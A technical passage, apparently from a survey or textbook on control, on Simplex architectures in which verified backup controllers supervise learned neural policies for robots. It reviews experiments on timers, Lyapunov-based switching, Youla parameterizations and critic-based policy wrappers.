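In 2025, Jäger and colleagues tested a one-sided timer on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path. Their policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on data from three standard controllers. The backup uses *pure pursuit*, which steers toward a point on the path a fixed distance ahead (here 1 meter), and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

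The recovery region and the timer came from simulating the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, or 1,190,700 runs. The starting states differed in distance from the path, heading and position between waypoints. A run counted as settled once the robot had stayed within 0.1 meters of the path for 1.5 seconds.

Some runs did not settle within the 15 seconds simulated. In one, the robot started only 0.5 meters from the path and kept weaving across it, although the swings were getting smaller. Jäger and colleagues limited the recovery region to exclude such states. Within that region, the largest path error in simulation was 0.681 meters. They subtracted the 0.05 meters that the robot can travel in one control period, so that the backup would take over in time. They set the timer to 12.45 seconds, the duration of the slowest recovery.

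They then ran the design in a more detailed simulator, with a fully trained policy and with one whose training they had deliberately stopped early. Each controller drove 30 times around a 70-meter track with square corners:

| Controller | Largest path error (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Undertrained policy alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Backup alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
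| Simplex with fully trained policy | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Simplex with undertrained policy | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 | 0.949 |

Both policies violated the 1-meter limit on their own, but neither did in the Simplex design. The undertrained policy's largest error fell from 2.753 to 0.936 meters, which is still well above the 0.681 meters that the analysis had predicted. Even the fully trained policy's error reached 0.708 meters. Jäger and colleagues attribute the excess to the track's sharp corners, which the random paths did not cover. The gap between the predicted error and the 1-meter limit was large enough to cover this excess, but the analysis did not guarantee that it would be.

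The long timer removed nearly all of the policy's speed advantage. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 meters in 12.45 seconds, which is most of one of the track's 7.5- or 10-meter straight segments. The Simplex design with the fully trained policy was hardly faster than the backup alone and strayed further from the path. Regulated pure pursuit, a standard controller that adapts its speed and how far ahead it aims, was almost twice as fast and also stayed within the limit. On a gently curving track, where the fully trained policy alone strayed by at most 0.23 meters, the Simplex design drove at almost exactly the policy's speed.

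### Several backups and a return at V ≤ αc

In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues replaced the timer with a smaller set and the single backup with several. For each backup, they find a matrix P and a level c such that V = xᵀPx provably decreases on the ellipsoid V ≤ c for every path curvature in a given range. Then, separately for narrow ranges of curvature, they compute further states from which the backup provably reaches this ellipsoid without exceeding the 1-meter limit. While driving, the module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the regions computed for the matching ranges, which makes the recovery region larger.

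In each 50-millisecond control period, the module predicts where the policy's command would lead. The policy keeps control if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. Otherwise, the backup that passed the previous test takes over. During a recovery, the module may change only to a backup with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so each recovery contains finitely many switches. Control returns to the policy when V ≤ αc, using the active backup's P and c.

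Jäger and colleagues examined 24 versions of regulated pure pursuit and chose two as backup controllers, with target speeds of 1 and 1.5 m/s. They first simulated the simplified equations from their proofs. They used one of the backups as the policy and reversed its steering for three seconds to imitate a fault. Predicting one period ahead was enough to keep the path error below 1 meter in all 4,000 runs. The backups returned control after 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average and 4.45 seconds at most. The robot and the recovery test differ from those of 2025, but these times suggest that a fixed 12.45-second timer can keep a backup in control much longer than necessary.

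A more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, required a longer prediction, as did the real robot. The robot drove in circles with radii between 1.1 and 5 meters while the researchers injected faults. The largest path errors, in meters, were as follows.

| Prediction horizon | Realistic simulation, one backup | Real robot, one backup | Real robot, two backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 | 11.44 | 10.82 |
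| 0.25 s | 1.22 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

A longer horizon makes the backup take over earlier, which leaves room for errors in the model. The researchers found a sufficient horizon by experiment, so the proofs do not cover this margin.

In the simulation they also varied α between 0.8 and 1 and found no systematic effect on the path error. For example, with a horizon of 0.5 seconds and the faster backup, the largest error was 0.77 meters for α = 0.8, 0.67 for 0.9 and 0.81 for 1. They explain that the takeover boundary lies well outside the ellipsoid, so even α = 1 leaves a gap between takeover and return. The tested range was also narrow, because distances scale with √α and α = 0.8 brings the return threshold only 11 percent closer to the path than α = 1. The main purpose of such a threshold is to prevent frequent switching, but the published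 comparison includes only path errors, not the number of switches.

On the real robot with a horizon of 0.5 seconds, there were no violations of the limit in 86 takeovers when only one backup or the other was available. When the module could use both, it violated the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers. The violations happened when control passed directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Such violations cannot happen in the model, because the module changes backups only if the predicted state is in the new backup's certified region. But the model includes only the robot's sideways distance and heading error, and assumes that its speed and turning rate change instantly. A real robot needs time to adjust, so the model is more likely to be wrong when the backup changes. Three violations are too few to be sure of the cause. There were no violations with a horizon of 0.75 seconds.

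With a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the design also supervised a neural network trained to imitate human driving on an urban test track. Excluding the start and end of the track, the backups had to act about once per run in three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds. The path error never exceeded 0.42 meters.

### Whether a common Lyapunov function replaces the timer

Jäger and colleagues verified the common Lyapunov function V, given by P, only for the closed loop of one backup at different path curvatures. V may increase under the learned policy, and it must increase when the reversed steering in their tests drives the robot away from the path. V is also not common to all the backups, because each has its own P. The verification therefore does not support their argument that the system is stable under arbitrary switching once the state has entered the ellipsoid, which would make dwell times unnecessary.

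The running pair shows how switching can fail even with a stable policy. Let mode 1 be the policy and mode 2 the backup, which takes over at V₂ = 4 and returns control at V₂ = 3.6, so α = 0.9. After each takeover, the backup needs 53 milliseconds to lower V₂ to 3.6, and the policy then raises it back to 4 within a few milliseconds. This cycle repeats forever, so the state never settles even though V₂ decreases whenever the backup acts.

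The robot still stays within its limit as long as the model is accurate and the module tests every command of the policy, with no dwell time needed. Each recovery also ends, because V keeps falling under the backup until it reaches αc. But the number of recoveries may be infinite, and the robot is not guaranteed to converge to its path. To guarantee convergence, the designer would have to show that V also decreases under the policy, and use the same V for all the backups.

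As in the microgrid design described earlier, the published switching logic does not apply the takeover test to the policy's first command after a return. Suppose the module rejects a command while V is already below αc. The backup acts for one period, the return condition holds, and the policy can then issue the same command unchecked. In 50 milliseconds this robot can move at most 7.5 centimeters and turn by about 19 degrees, so it would probably still be in the certified region. A faster machine might leave the region unless the takeover test were applied to this command as well.

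### Retraining the policy before it returns

A policy that regains control unchanged may soon repeat the command that caused the takeover. The *Neural Simplex Architecture* by Phan and colleagues therefore retrains the policy while the backup acts. At each step, it computes the command the policy would give and simulates its effect for one step without carrying it out. A command that would trigger a takeover receives a large penalty, and any other command receives the normal reward for the task. Because the policy learns only while the backup is in control, it stays fixed whenever it acts itself, as the prediction test requires.

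In 10,000 runs of the rover, 456 led to a takeover, and the policy received about 71,000 updates during them. Phan and colleagues then tested it without a backup from 1,000 starting states:

| Updates | Runs that would have triggered a takeover | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped much less than retraining during takeovers, probably because retraining concentrates on the states where the policy fails. The test on an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's blood sugar and whose backup turns off the insulin pump, started with a badly trained policy. With retraining, the policy triggered takeovers in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In the microgrid design, retraining also reduced the neural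 network's average settling time from 67.5 to 60.4 milliseconds, according to *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022).

Phan and colleagues say that the choice of return condition does not affect safety. This is true provided that, as they require, control never returns to the learned policy in a state where the takeover condition could hold. Even after retraining, 8 of the 1,000 rover runs would have triggered a takeover, so a decision module is still needed.

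Researchers disagree about whether the policy should learn from the backup's actions. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy for an inverted pendulum. When they trained it on the backup's action in place of each dangerous one, the finished policy chose a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead penalized the policy's own dangerous actions, the finished policy never chose one. A policy can't learn which actions are dangerous if it sees only safe ones in training.

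Cao and colleagues' 2024 design nevertheless adds the backup's actions to the policy's training data, and its timer also gives time to collect enough of them. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, their four-legged robot walked safely without the backup. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) stores the backup's experience separately from the policy's own, and draws more from the backup's when the state is closer to the safety limits. In experiments with a pole balanced on a cart, the backup rarely had to act after episode 50.

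Mao and colleagues also compared several designs on a simulated four-legged robot crossing rough and icy ground. Their design reached all four waypoints in 45 seconds, while their backup alone took 56 seconds. A version of the Neural Simplex Architecture collided with an obstacle after two waypoints. Its return condition may not have caused the collision, because the designs also used different backups. Mao and colleagues' backup updates its model of the robot at each takeover, and they argue that a fixed model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar ground.

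*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues against any abrupt takeover. While the backup acts, the outcome no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next takeover. The paper instead blends the two controllers' commands, as the quadrotor filter described earlier does. The policy then keeps some influence in all but the most dangerous states, and control returns gradually as the risk falls. Blending also reduces the random variation that the policy adds to its commands to learn. When both controllers have equal weight, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value. But a blended system may never settle at the origin, as the earlier example showed.

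## Designing controllers so that any switching is stable

A designer who does not want to limit the switching can instead change how the controllers are implemented. In *Switching Between Stabilizing Controllers* (2002), Hespanha and Morse proved that, for a linear plant with a known model, any finite set of linear controllers that each stabilize the plant can be implemented so that the closed loop is uniformly exponentially stable under arbitrary switching. Each controller, used alone, still responds to measurements exactly as before.

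### The freedom in a controller's memory

The controllers in the running example compute their commands from the plant's current state alone. Many controllers also have a state of their own, such as a running total of past errors or an estimate of a speed that no sensor measures. If y is the measurement and z the controller's internal state, a linear controller of this kind obeys

z' = Mz + Ny,  u = Cz + Dy.

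The plant receives only the command u. While one controller runs, the software can store Tz instead of the state z, for any invertible matrix T, and replace M, N and C with TMT⁻¹, TN and CT⁻¹ without changing u. But at a switch, the next controller starts from the numbers that the previous one left in memory, and its T determines which state z those numbers represent.

Suppose the two modes of the running pair described a controller's memory and not a plant. The software could store (√10 x₁, x₂) in mode 1 and (x₁, √10 x₂) in mode 2. The stored numbers then obey the same matrix in both modes,

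[−1 31.6; −31.6 −1],

so the sum of their squares decays under every switching signal. The same change of coordinates does not help with a plant, because a switch cannot make positions and speeds jump to match the new coordinates.

Hespanha and Morse use this method for any finite set of stable matrices. For each matrix A, they solve AᵀP + PA = −I, factor P as SᵀS and store Sz. The squared length of the stored vector is then a common Lyapunov function.

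### The Youla parameterization

The plant is still part of the loop, and the designer cannot choose its state. The *Youla parameterization*, a formula from the 1970s for all linear controllers that stabilize a given linear plant, avoids this problem. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains it in terms of prediction. The designer adds a model that predicts the measurements to one stabilizing base controller. Another system, the *Youla parameter* Q, turns the "surprises", the differences between the actual and predicted measurements, into an extra command v. Every stable Q gives a stabilizing controller, and every stabilizing linear controller corresponds to some stable Q.

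For the running pair, let mode 1 be the base loop, so that the plant obeys x' = A₁x + v. The model inside the controller obeys x̂' = A₁x̂ + v. Subtracting the two gives the surprise e = x − x̂, which obeys

e' = A₁e.

The extra command has canceled out, so the surprise decays to zero whatever Q does.

To produce mode 2, Q has to supply v = Δx, where Δ = A₂ − A₁ = [0 90; 90 0]. Give Q an internal state q with

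q' = A₂q + Δe,  v = Δ(q + e).

If q and x̂ both start at zero and mode 2 stays active, they remain equal. Then q + e = x, and the plant obeys x' = A₂x. To use mode 1, the software sets v to zero and keeps updating q.

This implementation is stable under arbitrary switching. The surprise decays by itself and drives q, which also decays. The surprise and q together determine v, which drives the plant. Nothing feeds back from the plant to the surprise, so there is no loop through which switching could destabilize the system. The system has the triangular form that was shown earlier to guarantee a common quadratic function.

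The drawback is that mode 2 takes effect gradually. After a switch to it, the command differs from Δx by Δ(q − x̂), and this difference takes time to decay, so under rapid switching the loop never behaves like the original pair. If the controller's memory starts at zero, no switching signal can take the state further than about 34 times its starting distance from the origin, whereas with the original controllers the distance could grow without bound.

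### Resetting the memory at a switch

The designer can reset the state of the Youla parameter Q at each switch instead of storing the states of the different parameters in matching coordinates. Hespanha and Morse require that the value of the new mode's Lyapunov function after the reset be no larger than that of the old mode's function before it. Setting Q's state to zero always satisfies this condition, so any coordinates will work. The reset applies only to Q, and the plant model keeps its state.

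A full reset discards Q's information about earlier surprises, so Q reacts only to new ones and the base controller alone must handle the remaining effects of the old ones.

### An aircraft example and the limits of the theorem

Hespanha and Morse apply their method to the roll angle of an aircraft. One controller is slow but insensitive to measurement noise, and the other is fast but sensitive to it. In the simulation, heavy noise lasts from t = 18 to t = 40. The fast controller acts until t = 22, the slow one until t = 42, and then the fast one again. The aircraft responds quickly when the noise is low, and the slow controller suppresses most of the noise when it is high. The combined controller needs nine state variables, whereas each original controller has three. This number depends on the size of the plant and the controllers but not on the number of controllers.

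The theorem requires every controller in the set to stabilize the plant by itself, so it does not cover a learned policy that nobody has shown to be stabilizing. It also assumes that the model matches the real plant. If they differ, the extra command no longer cancels out of the surprise, and the loop closes again. Hespanha and Morse point out that uniform exponential stability tolerates small errors, but the tolerance can be tiny. For the implementation of the running pair above, a simple estimate guarantees stability only if the error in the plant's matrix has a norm below about 0.001, although the matrix has entries as large as 100.

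### Neural networks as the Youla parameter

Q can be any stable system, including a stable neural network. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) uses a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), a network with memory. A REN is designed so that, for any values of its trainable parameters, two copies that start in different states but receive the same inputs converge exponentially. Training can therefore adjust the parameters freely, and every policy along the way stabilizes the modeled plant.

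Barbara and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear plants and test it on a linearized model of a cart balancing a 10-meter pole. The pole's mass ranges from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base controller assumes 0.2 kg. For comparison, they train a standard recurrent network that adds its output to the same base controller's command but receives the raw measurements.

Both policies perform well at the nominal mass. With light poles, the standard network looks stable for the length of a training run, but then the cart and pole diverge. The REN policy remains stable over the whole range of masses in tests eight times as long as the training runs. Its cost is close to that of a standard optimal controller with fixed gains that is given the true mass.

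Because the model has the wrong mass, stability in this experiment also requires a limit on how strongly the network's output can change with its input. The limit is 1.7 for the network that receives surprises. A REN that receives raw measurements needs a tighter limit of 0.15 for the same guarantee and performs much worse.

The guarantees are weaker for nonlinear plants. Barbara and colleagues show that two trajectories may fail to converge when the sensors measure only part of a nonlinear plant's state and unknown disturbances act on it, although the response to the disturbances stays bounded. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, proves that, if the controller can measure the full state, every smooth controller that exponentially stabilizes a rest position is a linear feedback plus the output of stable internal dynamics. This holds only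 in a region around the rest position, and the theorem gives no size for that region.

These results apply to networks with fixed parameters. If training continues while the machine runs, each update is a switch between two stable networks. To guarantee stability under these switches, the designer would again need a shared Lyapunov function or suitable resets.

### Accepting only actions that lower the backup's V

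An arbitrary policy may not correspond to any stable Q. The designer can still make switching safe by checking each of its actions against the backup controller's Lyapunov function V. Suppose that at every step the backup reduces V to at most βV, for some β below 1. The decision module predicts the next state under the policy's action and applies this test:

- If V at the predicted state is at most β times its current value, the policy's action goes ahead.
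- Otherwise the backup acts.

Consider the resulting controller, which applies the policy's action where it passes the test and the backup's action elsewhere. If the prediction is correct, then

V(x(k+1)) ≤ βV(x(k))

at every step. The backup alone satisfies the same inequality, so V is a common Lyapunov function for the backup and the tested policy, and arbitrary switching between them is stable. Like the invariance argument for a Simplex design, the proof uses no property of the policy. Every sublevel set of V is also invariant at the sampling times, so the test keeps the state in the recovery region too.

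In the running example, let mode 1 be the policy and mode 2 the backup, with V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂², and assume sampling is fast enough to treat as continuous. V₂ changes at a rate of −2V₂ in mode 2 and −2V₂ − 1,980x₁x₂ in mode 1. If the policy must reduce V₂ at least as fast as the backup, it may act only where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the backup acts in the other two quadrants. This is the rule found earlier to converge faster than either controller alone.

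### The cost of forbidding detours

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learning agent only actions that lower a Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount D. If L is positive everywhere outside a goal set, the agent reaches the goal whichever of these actions it chooses. It takes at most L₀/D steps, rounded up, where L₀ is the starting value of L, because an agent still outside the goal after that many steps would have an L of zero or below. The rule has to change inside the goal set, where L may not be able to fall by another D.

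Their test was a pendulum that a weak motor must swing upright. The motor cannot lift it directly and has to add energy over several swings. L is the energy still missing, and each action runs one simple controller for up to a second. Perkins and Barto trained agents with different sets of controllers, 25 times each:

| Controllers available to the agent | First ten test trials that reached the goal | Average time to the goal in the last 1,000 test trials (s) |
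|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 21.0 |
| The same two and constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | 19.8 |
| Constant torque in either direction | 82.4% | 19.5 |
| Constant torque in either direction and a balancing controller | 50.4% | 18.7 |

The agent that had to add energy at every step never failed, and its longest test trial took 35.2 seconds. Each of the other agents had some test trials that timed out after 900 steps. But once fully trained, the restricted agent was the slowest. The motor adds energy fastest when the pendulum moves quickly, so braking near the end of a swing to turn the pendulum around sooner saves time. The restricted agent is not allowed to do this because braking briefly lowers the energy.

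This is a real cost of the decrease test, because good solutions to many tasks involve such detours. A designer can reduce the cost by allowing a bounded budget for increases. For example, the module can compare V with a falling limit and not with its last value. It admits an action if the predicted state satisfies

V(x(k+1)) ≤ Cβ^(k+1) V(x(0)),

with a constant C above 1. If V is below the limit at step k and the backup acts, V is still below the limit at step k + 1, since both shrink by at least the factor β. By induction V never exceeds the limit, so the system remains uniformly exponentially stable. With C = 4, the policy may raise V to nearly four times its starting value. The set V ≤ 4V(x(0)) must then lie inside the recovery region, so a larger budget leaves fewer safe starting states.

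### A learned critic in place of V

A suitable V may be hard to find for complicated machines. Many reinforcement learning methods train a policy together with a *critic*, a network that estimates the total future reward from each state. If rewards are highest at the goal, the critic's estimate should rise as the system approaches it, so the negative of that estimate is a natural candidate for V.

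Osinenko and coworkers have developed this idea in several papers. An agent with an imperfectly trained critic may fail to reach its goal, so *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) supports the agent with a policy known to reach it. The paper also notes that arbitrary switching between two policies may miss a goal that each reaches alone. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024) applies the method to a mobile robot. During learning, the agent may update its critic only if the update preserves a Lyapunov-like condition. When no such update exists, a known stabilizing controller moves the robot closer to the goal until one does.

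Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, apply a simpler rule to a policy and critic that are already trained. The wrapper stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's value at the initial state. Outside the goal set, the policy acts if the critic's value at the current state exceeds the reference by at least ν, and the wrapper then raises the reference to the new value. Otherwise, a fallback controller acts, except that with some probability the policy acts instead. The designer chooses this probability's initial value, which can be as high as 1, and how quickly it shrinks toward zero.

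This rule works even if the critic is not a true Lyapunov function. If the critic's value starts at v₀ and never exceeds v_max, the reference can rise at most (v_max − v₀)/ν times. The expected total number of random exceptions is finite, so they also stop with probability 1. After that, only the fallback acts, and it is assumed to reach the goal from every state. This is a stronger assumption than in a Simplex design, where the backup has to work only from its recovery region.

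Malaniya and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments, with 100 trials per setting. Some of their results for the pendulum with a well-trained policy are below. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Average return | Trials that ended at the goal | Steps under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic test, no random exceptions | −215 | 100% | 88% |
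| Critic test, small random budget | −203 | 100% | 85% |
| Critic test, very large random budget | −306 | 84% | 60% |
| Policy alone | −341 | 77% | 0% |

With few or no random exceptions, the combination reached the goal every time and had a better return than either controller alone, even though the policy chose only about one action in eight.

But the theorem guarantees only eventual success, which can come very late. For the pendulum, v_max is 0 and ν is 0.0155. From a state where the critic's value is −300, the rule could accept the policy more than 19,000 times, while a trial lasts only 200 steps. The random budget can cause the same delay. In a task where a robot may collect a moving treasure before it goes to its goal, one setting allowed an expected total of about 1,300 random exceptions in trials of 1,000 steps. The robot ended at the goal in only 6 percent of trials, even with a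 well-trained policy.

A poor policy can also make performance worse than with the fallback alone. With a badly trained policy for an underwater vehicle, the version without random exceptions still reached the goal in every trial, but its average return was −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback.

### Errors in V and in the model

If the fallback is not certain to work from every state, the proof has to rely on V, and a learned V may be wrong at states that were not sampled in training. At those states the fallback might raise V, and then rejecting the policy's action would not help. A solver therefore has to prove that V decreases throughout a whole region. Malaniya and colleagues mention tools that compute certified bounds on a network's output, though they did not need them in their experiments.

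Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, removes the fallback and adjusts the critic while the system runs, so that its value keeps falling. This method needs a known model, and a suitable adjustment does not always exist. In Osinenko's counterexample, the plant is x' = x + u, the critic is V = θx² with θ between 0.1 and 1, and the command is u = −2θx. With θ fixed at 0.75, V falls at the rate 0.75x². At θ = 0.1, however,

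V' = 0.16x² + θ'x²,

and θ cannot fall any further, so V must rise. For a cart that swings up a pole, Osinenko's controller passed tests from 600 sampled starting states. The paper treats these as numerical evidence and proves a decrease only near the upright position.

Even with a correct V, a wrong model can make the module accept an action that raises V. The designer can add a margin. If V = xᵀPx, the largest eigenvalue of P is p_max, and each prediction is off by at most ε, it is enough to require

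√V(predicted state) + ε√p_max ≤ √β √V(current state).

The policy's accepted actions then lower V on the real plant too. The backup is subject to the same errors, so V is certain to keep falling only while √V is above

ε√p_max / (1 − √β).

This is 10ε√p_max for a backup that reduces V by 19 percent per step and about 100ε√p_max for one that reduces it by 2 percent, so a slow backup needs a much more accurate model.

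The rule by Malaniya and colleagues evaluates only the current state, so it avoids prediction errors but cannot reject an action that is about to violate a constraint. Malaniya and colleagues state that the method does not prevent such violations.
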